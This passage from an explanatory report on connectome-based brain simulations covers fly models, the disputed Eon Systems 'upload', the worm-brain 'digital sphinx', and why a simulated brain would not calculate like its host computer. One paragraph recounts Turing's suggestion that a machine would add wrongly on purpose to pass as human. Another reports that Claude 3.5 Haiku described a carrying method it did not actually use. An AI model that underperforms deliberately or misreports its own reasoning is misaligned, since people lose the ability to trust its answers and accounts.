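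Shiu and colleagues also ran a random-network control to test whether their result depended on the fly's wiring. They shuffled the connection weights and activated the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second. MN9 fired in every run with the real weights and in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the route from sugar to MN9 depends on the fly's own wiring. But the researchers had set the 0.275 mV to make the real network respond, which gave it an advantage. A harder test would be to retune each shuffled network before trying it on the other predictions.

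In total, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test agreed with experiments. Without the screen, the figure was 84 per cent.

### Training the unknown parameters on a visual task

Shiu's team used one set of values across the whole brain for the synapse strengths and cell properties that the map lacks. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead had a computer search for values that would let the network perform its task.

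One model covered the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these cells signal through graded voltages, so the model had no spikes. Its builders pieced the wiring together from partial maps and repeated it across the visual field. This is reasonable because the fly's visual system is a very regular grid.

Cells of the same type shared a resting voltage and a time constant, and all synapses from one type to another had the same strength, so ten synapses from one type of cell to another were exactly twice as strong as five. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers to estimate, compared with more than a million without the map.

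They trained the network on video clips to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small additional network, the decoder, turned the neurons' activity into the estimate. Detecting motion requires comparing the present image with an earlier one. The decoder received only the activity at a single instant, so the fly network had to make that comparison.

The researchers trained the model without recordings from neurons, so they could use recordings as an independent check. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or dimming light, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also predicted that the cells called T4 and T5 are sensitive to the direction of motion, as experiments had shown.

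Both the wiring and the training contributed to this result. With real wiring but random parameters, the model still separated cells that prefer brightening from cells that prefer darkening, but it predicted direction poorly. When the researchers gave the model only the connections between cell types, without those between individual cells, it predicted activity poorly even after training.

The 50 versions of the model differed in how a cell type called T4c behaved. In living flies, T4c responds to upward motion. In the model, T4c preferred upward motion in some versions, downward in others and neither in the rest, and these groups had average errors on the training task of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the direction reversed. So even a known wiring diagram and a known task leave more than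 one solution, which is another case of degeneracy. Versions with the correct T4c responses also gave the correct responses for two types of cell that feed into it, so a recording from one cell type can help to rule out wrong values for others.

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the approach works partly because real neurons connect to few of the cells they could reach. To test this, they built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and its task. The typical correlation between the reconstructed and original responses was 0.85 when a network had 10 per cent of its possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80 per cent. When the researchers also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the typical correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

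### Eon Systems and the "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Uploading an animal means copying its brain into a computer so that the copy behaves as the original would. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but noted that it could not form long-term memories and that the map of the fly's neurons did not include the motor neurons in its body.

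Two days later the company published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Eon had combined three published models: Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a fly. Shiu had become Eon's head of engineering.

The program runs the brain and the body in turn, 15 ms at a time. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. For example, sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then calculates which neurons fire. The program reads the activity of a few chosen output neurons, and other programs called controllers turn it into movement. One neuron type sets forward speed, two set steering, one triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. The body's movement changes what the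 fly senses next.

The walking controller was a slightly modified version of one that came with NeuroMechFly and had been trained to imitate the walk of real flies. The brain model therefore supplies only commands like "faster" or "turn left", and the controller converts them into movements of the six legs. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, does much of that work, but FlyWire did not map it.

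A fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon used a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. They compared these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without simulating its engine. They described the visual model's activity as "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

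### What the 91 per cent measured

The figure of 91 per cent almost certainly comes from Shiu's paper, in which that share of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Andregg did not explain the figure, but he cited the paper for the neuron model. Shiu and colleagues published their model, which simulated a brain without a body, in October 2024, 17 months before Eon's video. Most of the predictions were about whether activating a cell type would move the proboscis, and others were about which neurons respond to a taste or to touch. None of them tested walking, steering or the search for food, which take up much of the video.

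A launch text reproduced on the website Human Progress as *The first multi behavior brain upload* put the earlier brain model's accuracy in predicting "motor behavior" at 95 per cent. That matches the score in the screen of 106 cell types.

In The Verge's article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, noted that the company's technical account did not explain the 91 per cent either and that the virtual fly does not fly. He said it needed to be compared with real data on clearly defined measures.

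### Criticism and the company's reply

Kenneth Hayworth, a connectome researcher who wants uploading to succeed and has long advocated preserving brains for it, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He wrote that biologists still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse in the fly behaves, and that a real upload is probably years or decades away.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, made a more technical criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argued that a body able to balance and walk by itself can turn almost any signal into apparent behaviour, which hides errors in the brain model. It also pointed out that the flickering neurons in the video belong to the visual model, while a different model steers the body. A viewer would naturally assume that these neurons make the fly move.

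Srinivas Turaga, a senior member of the team behind the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network joined to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). His own laboratory had already shown that realistic movement doesn't require a brain map. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, an announcement from his research centre, Janelia, describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

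Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that it was fair to say "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg stood by the claim but told The Verge that the fly was not a perfect replica and that there are "different levels" of upload. But if uploads come in levels, Shiu's model would already count as one at some level without any body, and so would many ordinary models of neurons.

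Eon's virtual fly also isn't a copy of one particular animal, as an upload would be. It combines wiring from one fly with a visual system assembled from other maps, a body scanned from another fly and a walk learned from still others.

Turaga's criticism is strongest for walking. A brain model with shuffled weights would probably still produce a fly that walks, because the controller already produces the leg movements. But it would rarely make the fly eat, since MN9 fired in only one of Shiu's 100 shuffled runs. The connectome may therefore help determine when Eon's fly feeds or grooms but contribute almost nothing to how it moves its legs. Eon's engineers could check this by running the same scene with a shuffled brain, but they reported no such comparison.

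### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released a model that pairs a worm's nervous system with a fly's body. They had started it in December 2025, after Brunton reviewed several grant applications that proposed to join connectomes to virtual bodies. The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in August 2026.

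In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) combined the worm's 302-neuron connectome with a simulated fly body that had 42 leg motors and 148 sensors reporting joint angles and how fast they were changing. They sent the sensor signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures, ignoring what each neuron senses in a real worm. They never adjusted the worm's synapses.

They trained only the last part, a decoder that turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to favor those that score higher. The score depended on how closely the virtual legs followed recordings of real flies walking.

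The chimera walked realistically, with the right joint movements and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the model was "scientifically meaningless" and that realistic behaviour does not show that a model's brain is realistic.

They argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. As the fly's legs swing, the sensor signals rise and fall, and each sensory neuron receives its own mixture of them. The network passes these mixtures along, so its motor neurons carry many different and slightly delayed versions of the leg rhythm. The decoder only has to learn which combination of these versions goes with which forces. Any network that produces enough variety would work, whether its connections come from a worm, a fly or a random number generator. Engineers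 rely on this when they use fixed random networks, and it fits Nichele's finding that randomised wiring often did better than the worm's.

Brunton and colleagues did not run the model with a random network. One of eLife's reviewers asked them to try random connections, a shuffled connectome and other simple systems in the worm's place. Another reviewer pointed out that worms crawl by undulating, so the worm's circuits might have contributed a useful rhythm. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis and a fuller description of the methods.

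The missing control weakens the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing. The main lesson still holds, because one realistic walk with the wrong brain is enough to show that a realistic walk doesn't prove the brain is the right one.

A third reviewer doubted that the model was meaningless, since a network that turns a rhythm into coordinated steps may resemble what a fly's nerve cord does. The reviewer suspected that walking is an easy case because many circuits can produce rhythms, and that the worm network would be harder to train for a task such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how the researchers could have recognised a bad model if they had used a fly's brain and realistic senses. They could not have told from the walk and would have had to compare the neurons' activity with recordings, as Lappalainen's team did.

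### Models that the sphinx does not discredit

The sphinx shows the danger of putting a powerful trained network between a brain model and a body. Shiu's brain model has no such network. The researchers activated identified taste neurons and measured the response of MN9, a motor neuron whose effect on the proboscis biologists already knew. A worm's connectome could not have replaced the fly's in this experiment, because it contains no MN9.

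Lappalainen's model included training and a decoder, so it was open to the same objection. But the researchers tested it against recordings not used in training, and its predictions got worse when they removed details of the wiring.

| Model | What the researchers fitted or trained | Result with wrong or less detailed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | One number | MN9 fired in 1 of 100 shuffled runs |
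| Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024 | 734 parameters and a decoder | Poor predictions of activity |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Walking controller, with links to the brain set by hand | None reported |
| Brunton and colleagues, 2026 | Decoder between worm neurons and fly legs | Realistic walking with a worm's wiring |

Eon's fly lies somewhere between these cases. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, but Eon says its engineers set the links between brain and body by hand and trained only the controllers. If so, the sphinx uses a different method from Eon's. Brunton's team could not have copied Eon's method because Eon had released neither a scientific paper nor its code. They had to choose their own task and design.

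Links set by hand are fixed but not measured. To measure one, an experimenter would have to record how fast a steering neuron fires in a living fly and how sharply the fly turns. Eon suggested such recordings as a way to improve its model. With measured links, a modeller could no longer adjust the interface to hide a fault in the simulated brain, and a random network would be much less likely to pass.

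### The male fly's nervous system and the games

In September 2026 researchers at Janelia, with help from Google, released a map of the central nervous system of an adult male fly, including both the brain and the ventral nerve cord. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the total as about 166,700 neurons. A modeller can now follow a signal from the sense organs through the brain to the motor neurons that control the muscles, which addresses the gap Andregg mentioned in March. Modellers still need better simulated muscles and senses, and someone has to work out what thousands of sensory and motor neurons do.

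Within days, programmers had posted videos of the fly's network playing video games. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, reported versions that played Doom and Super Mario 64. Others played Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, and one traded Bitcoin.

Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber program was trained on a single song, made little use of its visual input and failed on other songs. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" where other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of it or let training change its own weights.

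He enjoyed the demonstrations and thought some real science might come of them, but considered a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem. The connectome is public, so any of these programmers could run the missing control by shuffling the wiring, repeating the training and comparing the scores. If the shuffled network played Doom just as well, the fly's wiring would not have improved the original network's performance.

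## Why a simulated brain would not calculate or copy knowledge like a computer

Any computer that can run the fly's network through a game of Doom can also multiply two nine-digit numbers in about a billionth of a second. The computer uses its arithmetic to work out what each simulated neuron does next. The simulated brain has only what those neurons compute, so it would not share the computer's speed at arithmetic or load new knowledge the way a computer loads a file.

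### Arithmetic at two levels

Consider a point neuron with a time constant of 20 ms and a steady drive of 20 mV. If its voltage is 10 mV above rest, a program that advances in steps of 1 ms finds the next value like this:

$$10 + \frac{1}{20}(20 - 10) = 10.5\ \text{mV}$$

The host computer does the arithmetic in each neuron's equation almost perfectly, even for billions of neurons. Suppose the simulated brain is trying to add 34,957 and 70,764. Those numbers exist only as patterns of firing in the network, not in any neuron's equation, and the answer has to come from the way some cells affect others. The program never passes the two numbers to the host's adding circuits.

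Running the simulation with more precise arithmetic would not make the simulated brain better at addition. Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that rounding and step size can strongly affect how a simulated network behaves. But greater precision brings the program closer to the model's equations, and if those equations describe a brain that makes mistakes in addition, the program will reproduce those mistakes.

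In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Someone who forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds would make this mistake.

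Later in the paper, Turing writes that an interrogator could recognise a machine by its "deadly accuracy", so a machine built for the game would hide its ability to add perfectly by making mistakes on purpose. A faithful simulation of a brain would not have that ability, and would lose track of a carried digit for the same reasons a person does.

Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, which come from faults in the machinery, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine works as designed but its output is false. If a simulated brain answered 105621, it would be making an error of conclusion, even though the computer running it had made no error of functioning.

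Turing gave the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and was slightly inaccurate. He suggested that a digital computer imitating it should answer a request for π by picking at random from values between 3.12 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 only 55 per cent of the time. The computer could work out π to far more places, but that would make it a worse imitation.

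The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied this reasoning to thinking machines in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he speculated that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. He pointed out that people's own hardware does elaborate calculations, but nobody can load numbers into their neurons to add up a grocery bill. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a philosophy student explains that a program that calculated as people do would sometimes get careless, write illegibly and doodle, and would be no more reliable than a shop clerk adding up a bill by hand.

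The students in that dialogue also discuss a simulated hurricane, which doesn't flood the machine room because its rain falls only inside the simulation. The separation works in the other direction too, so a simulated person can't use the speed of the host computer's circuits.

The speeds involved differ enormously. CerebroSim's host sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations a second, and a person, or a human-like model such as Spaun, may need about 0.4 seconds to count silently from one number to the next. If a host that fast ran a human-like model in real time, then during a single count it would perform

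$$24.44 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 10^{16}\ \text{operations}$$

The same operations could add about ten quadrillion pairs of numbers if the computer used them directly for arithmetic. A simulation that runs slower than real time takes even longer for each count. The computer running the original Spaun model took over an hour each time the model counted up by one.

### Why brains are slow at sums

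A neuron sums its inputs, but slowly and inexactly. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo estimates that brain cells can perform at most about a thousand basic operations a second, compared with ten billion for a personal computer. Noise changes quantities such as firing rates by a few per cent, so their precision is 1 in 100 at best, compared with 1 in 4.2 billion for a 32-bit number in a computer.

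Luo explains that brains compensate by doing many things at once and by pooling signals. If n neurons carry the same quantity, each with independent noise of size σ, the noise in their average is

$$\sigma_{mean} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so 100 neurons give a precision of about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. This is a poor way to do exact sums. Suppose a brain held Turing's answer, 105,721, as one averaged firing rate. To land on the right whole number about two times in three, the noise would have to be half a unit, or 1 part in 211,000. That would take about 4.5 million neurons, and more if they shared some of their noise.

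It doesn't follow that neurons can't add exactly. McCulloch and Pitts's threshold units can do it if a designer connects them for the purpose. Write both numbers in binary. In each column, let a and b be the two digits and c the carry from the column to the right. One unit computes the new carry C, and a second computes the digit S of the answer:

$$C = 1\ \text{if}\ a+b+c \ge 2, \qquad S = 1\ \text{if}\ a+b+c-2C \ge 1$$

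Turing's sum has 17 binary columns, so 34 reliable units could compute it. If each carry took 10 ms to reach the next column, the whole sum would take less than a fifth of a second.

The human brain has billions of neurons, but the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (1997) writes in *The Number Sense* that it has no specialised arithmetic processor, and that multiplying two digits takes millions of neurons spread over many areas. People evolved a rough sense of quantity, which rats and pigeons share, but for exact sums people use circuits that also serve other purposes, including language. Dehaene suspects that people store the multiplication table as sequences of words, which would explain why even fluent bilinguals prefer to calculate in the language they used at school. Human memory also works by association, so 7 × 8 can bring to mind 54 and 64 as well as 56.

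Dehaene also timed the steps of an easier task, deciding whether a digit is larger or smaller than 5. Electrodes on volunteers' scalps picked up activity in visual areas after about 100 ms, and signs that the brain had recognised the digit's shape by about 150 ms. Activity related to the digit's size appeared at about 190 ms. The volunteers began preparing to press a key at about 250 ms and pressed it at about 400 ms. A simulation that reproduced these steps at their natural pace would also take about 400 ms of biological time.

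Brain damage can remove one of these abilities and leave others. Dehaene describes a patient, Mr N, who could no longer multiply but could still tell which of two numbers was larger. A simulated brain with faults in the wrong place might therefore be unable to multiply, even if the computer running it multiplies perfectly.

*Shortcomings of the Brain* (Buonomano, 2012) traces the brain's strengths and weaknesses to the fact that each neuron connects to thousands of others. This makes the brain good at recognising patterns and using context, but not well suited to numerical calculation and prone to false memories.

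Buonomano, Dehaene and Luo all wrote about living brains, and their evidence applies to a simulation only to the extent that it copies the relevant wiring and timing. An accurate copy would inherit the brain's slow, borrowed methods of calculating. A network that only matches a brain's number of neurons might not have those methods or any other way to calculate. CerebroSim's connections are random and fixed, which gives no reason to expect that it could add 2 and 2.

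### Arithmetic in trained language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can be used to test part of this argument because they also run on hardware with very fast arithmetic and learn to calculate from examples. *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that a machine that learns other skills first may pick up arithmetic in a roundabout way, much as children do.

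In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found such a route in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They separated the model's activity into features, patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and worked out which features influenced which. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other handled the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" pointed to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

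When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. The model's processors had performed a vast number of exact additions and multiplications to produce that reply, but nobody had programmed them to add 36 and 59. The network had learned its own method in training and could not use the processors' exact arithmetic to add the two numbers.

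This supports the distinction between host and network, but not the claim that a network must be slow. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is not a model of a brain, gave the sum without anything like a 30-second pause. The slowness comes from copying a brain's wiring and timing.

Multiplication is harder for both people and networks. In *The "Router" in Your Head*, Zimmer (2010) challenged readers to multiply 357 by 289 without a pencil, and expected most to lose track of the numbers partway. Working by columns requires keeping many numbers in mind.

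| Column | Products to add | Total with carry | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 = 63 | 63 | 3 |
| Tens | 5×9 + 7×8 = 101 | 107 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 3×9 + 5×8 + 7×2 = 81 | 91 | 1 |
| Thousands | 3×8 + 5×2 = 34 | 43 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | 3×2 = 6 | 10 | 10 |

The answer is 103,173. The middle digits are the hardest because each depends on several products and on the carry from the columns to its right.

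Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks of the type used in language models to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing down the intermediate steps. With ordinary training, the networks almost never got a whole product right. The researchers then trained a network on examples that included the intermediate steps, and gradually removed them. This network learned to multiply correctly by storing the products of pairs of digits and retrieving them to calculate later digits.

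The two kinds of training produced networks of the same design, running on the same kind of hardware. The difference in their arithmetic therefore came from their weights, as the argument about simulated brains predicts. The result also shows that a network can learn to overcome a weakness in arithmetic without access to the host computer's multiplier.

### Copying a whole network

A stored simulation is a set of numbers that records the connections, their weights, the voltages and the spikes traveling between cells, and a program can copy all of them exactly. Both copies will behave identically if they receive the same inputs and random numbers and the host computer performs the steps in the same order. *Everything and More*, a paper on the prospects of whole brain emulation, describes the goal as a software model of a mind that someone could store and download to new hardware.

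The ability to copy a whole simulated brain would be an advantage over a living one. If one simulated student spent five years learning Chinese, an operator could make a thousand copies who all spoke it. Each copy would be large, but a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer the 1.2 petabytes needed for 100 trillion synapses in about 27 hours.

The copying is exact only once the network is inside a computer. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers who reconstructed a fruit fly larva's brain from microscope images appear to have missed some of its synapses. If human memories depend on synapses, similar omissions in a scan of a person's brain could erase or distort those memories, and every later copy would have the same damage.

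### Copying one piece of knowledge

Copying an entire simulated brain is easy because nobody has to know what any of its numbers mean. Moving one skill from one simulated brain to another is harder. According to The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, critics of comparing brains to computers note that people don't download apps to their brains. An app works on many computers because its programmers keep it separate from other software and write it for a shared set of instructions, which two brains don't have.

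A tiny network shows the difficulty. Network A has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two inner units. The first inner unit passes on x₁ and the second passes on x₂. The output adds them with weights 2 and 3, so A computes

$$2x_1 + 3x_2$$

Network B gives the same output as Network A for every input, but its inner units are swapped. Its first unit passes on x₂ with weight 3, and its second passes on x₁ with weight 2.

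Now A learns that x₁ matters more and raises its first weight from 2 to 5, so that it computes 5x₁ + 3x₂. Suppose an engineer copies the new weight to the same place in B. That place belongs to x₂, so B now computes

$$2x_1 + 5x_2$$

If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 1, A gives 53 and B gives 25. The engineer copied the number correctly, but that did not transfer what A had learned to B.

With only two inner units, an engineer can easily find the swap by giving both networks the same inputs and comparing how the units respond. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, although comparing responses can still help. The method fails when the units have no counterparts. Suppose network C also produces 2x₁ + 3x₂, but one inner unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other computes x₁ − x₂, with outgoing weights of 2.5 and −0.5. To match what A has learned, C needs both weights to change, to 4 and 1. If the engineer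 changes only the first, C computes 3.5x₁ + 4.5x₂, which also changes the coefficient of x₂ when it should have stayed at 3.

No single weight in C represents the importance of x₁. Real brains are probably more like C than B, since many cells take part in each memory and each cell takes part in many. Even two worms whose neurons match one for one can differ in many of their synaptic connections, and human brains lack that one-for-one match. So an engineer could not paste a simulated pianist's skill into a simulated mathematician, who would have to learn it instead.

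### When copies can share what they learn

The problem disappears if the two networks start out identical. As Geoffrey Hinton discusses in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the weights of a digital network are separate from the hardware, so many copies of one network can run in parallel on different data and combine what they learn.

Suppose two copies of network A, which computes 2x₁ + 3x₂, learn from different examples. One learns to raise the first weight by 3, and the other to raise the second by 1. Adding both changes to both copies gives 5x₁ + 4x₂, so each copy gains from examples it never received. This works because each weight has the same role in both copies. Developers routinely train large models this way, combining the proposed changes from many copies at every step.

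Hinton uses the term mortal computation for computing in which the weights work only on the particular hardware that learned them. He suggests that such hardware could be far more energy-efficient, but its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Another machine could acquire that knowledge only by distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce another's outputs. A living brain is mortal in this sense, and teaching is a slow form of distillation.

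A simulated brain on an ordinary computer would count as digital under Hinton's distinction, so identical copies could in principle pool their learning, but they would have to do it often. If one copy of A learned to raise the first weight from 2 to 5 while another learned to lower it to 1, adding the changes would give 4, which suits neither. Copies that ran separately for years could end up using the same synapses for different memories. Brains also grow and remove synapses, so the copies' synapses would gradually stop matching. Models with static synapses would have no learned changes to pool.

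### Faster runs, edits and calculators

A simulation would still have abilities a living brain lacks, because an operator could run it faster, pause it, edit it or give it a calculator. All of these could make it more useful, but only some would change what the network itself can do.

Running a simulated brain faster would not make it calculate like a computer. Turing noted in 1950 that computer parts comparable to nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. A brain simulation running a thousand times faster than real time would answer the addition problem in his paper in 30 ms instead of 30 seconds, but it could still give the same wrong answer, 105621. At the Digital Brain's fastest rate, it would take more than half an hour. A fast simulation could check its work many times before a person had finished once, which would catch many mistakes, but each attempt would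 use the same method.

The operator could also run several copies and take the majority answer. If each copy were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority of three copies would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The copies would need different random numbers, because identical runs would all make the same mistake.

Pausing the simulation gives people outside it time to look something up, and saved states let them undo an error and try again, but these don't change the network's weights either.

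In principle, an engineer could change a simulated brain's network by adding the 34-unit adding circuit. The hard part would be connecting the circuit to the cells that represent digits, which requires knowing how that particular brain represents them. Spaun's designers could make that connection because they chose how Spaun represents numbers, but nobody knows well enough how a human brain does.

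Several people who commented on the LessWrong post favoured the calculator. One argued that a machine with a built-in calculator would be excellent at arithmetic, and that the calculator would for practical purposes be part of it. Another replied that people can use calculators too. Both are right, and they disagree about whether the calculator counts as part of the machine. If a simulated person reads a simulated screen and presses simulated keys, they are using a calculator as a living person does, and the reading and typing take the usual biological time. A direct link to the neurons would be quicker, but its designers would still have to translate firing patterns into digits and back.

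Either way, the combined system would add perfectly, even though the neurons would not. If the operator removed the link, the simulated brain would go back to dropping carries. Similarly, the program that moved the legs of Eon's virtual fly was not part of its brain model.

Practice would change a simulated brain's abilities, provided its synapses could learn. If the simulation ran at a thousand times real time, ten years of training in mental arithmetic would take less than four days. The simulated brain might become as quick as the best human calculators, but it would have to learn the skill through practice, as they did.

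## The tests used to judge a brain simulation

A simulated brain could practise arithmetic, or pool what its copies had learned, only if it reproduced the parts of a brain that make learning possible. Neuroscientists test whether a model reproduces an animal's brain by comparing what the model contains with what the brain contains, and what the model does with what the animal does. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

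### Levels of emulation

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom sorted possible emulations into eleven levels of detail. The coarsest treats the brain as a set of modules and ignores what happens inside them, and the finest goes down to quantum effects. Spiking networks are level 4, and models of branching cells with ion channels are level 5.

Only some models have a level of detail in this sense. Linssen and Koene compare two weather forecasts, one calculated from the statistics of previous days and the other from a simulation of air currents. Both may be right about tomorrow. But only the simulation has parts that correspond to parts of the atmosphere, so a modeller can make it more detailed by adding more of them. Linssen and Koene expect such a model to work better in conditions it was never adjusted for.

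Sandberg and Bostrom also listed degrees of success, starting with an inventory of the brain's parts and then a complete scan. A functional emulation produces basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep or waking. A species-generic emulation has the species' full range of behaviour and learning, and an individual emulation resembles its original more than it resembles any other brain. Nobody has built a species-generic emulation of any animal, even the worm.

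### The scales of 2025

A single ranking by detail cannot describe a model with elaborate neurons and invented wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore rated models separately on ten dimensions, each from 0 to 3. These are the main ones, with their wording shortened:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Simple statistical rules | Complex rules from systematic studies or partial maps | Complete, verified connectome |
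| Share of neurons | Small circuit | One or more brain areas | About the whole brain | About the whole body |
| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Subclasses, or differences between layers | Diverse, perhaps with non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Limited, such as short-term | More extensive, such as spike-timing rules | Growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuron model | None specified | Firing-rate units | Point neurons | Compartments |
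| Chemical modulation | None | One modulator | Several | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower | Pace of spikes | Microseconds |
| Behaviour | None | Simple responses | Simple feedback loops | Complex behaviours |
| Learning | None | Over seconds | Over days | Over years |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web edition of the survey, sets five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation": nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, at least point neurons, and timing fine enough for spikes. A model can qualify without scoring 3 in every category, and plasticity, modulation and a body are not required. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons, sets a much higher bar for a "biologically faithful" emulation, which must also have multi-compartment neurons,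 growing and shrinking connections, interacting modulators and a virtual body.

The survey first set the threshold for a "whole brain" simulation at 90 per cent of the animal's neurons, and the web edition raises it to 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. The best-known fly model, by Shiu and colleagues, meets the first threshold but not the second, because it simulates 127,400 of about 140,000 neurons, or 91 per cent.

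The share of neurons simulated is also an odd measure for a human brain. Schons mentions a 2021 Japanese simulation of the cerebellum's 68 billion neurons, which covered 79 per cent of the neurons in a human brain but none in the cortex.

Two of the survey's five authors, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, build the kind of models it rates. The web edition discloses that Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, which released its virtual fly after the survey. Few people know these models better, and the underlying data are public, so others can check the ratings. Still, the minimum requirements suit the kind of model Shiu built, which combines point neurons with a connectome.

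The survey found that no simulation scores highly on every dimension and that some features appear in none. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a chart of the scores for 12 landmark simulations shows strong modelling of connections but limited checks of behaviour.

### The cases on the scales

The scores below come from applying the wording of the scales to ten of the simulations described in earlier sections, not from Zanichelli and colleagues. Someone else could reasonably set many of these scores a point higher or lower.

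| Model | Connectivity | Neurons | Cell types | Plasticity | Neuron model | Modulation | Timing | Behaviour | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaun, 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue Brain circuit, 2015 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
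| BAAIWorm, 2024 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shiu's fly brain, 2024 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lappalainen's fly vision, 2024 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eon's fly, 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The modulation and learning columns are the emptiest, with scores only for Spaun, which learns in the gambling task from a reward signal that represents dopamine. IBM's network had synapses that could change, so it scores 2 for plasticity, but nobody showed that it learned anything.

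None of the ten models meets all five requirements for a minimal emulation. Shiu's model comes closest, but it falls short on cell types because its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit.

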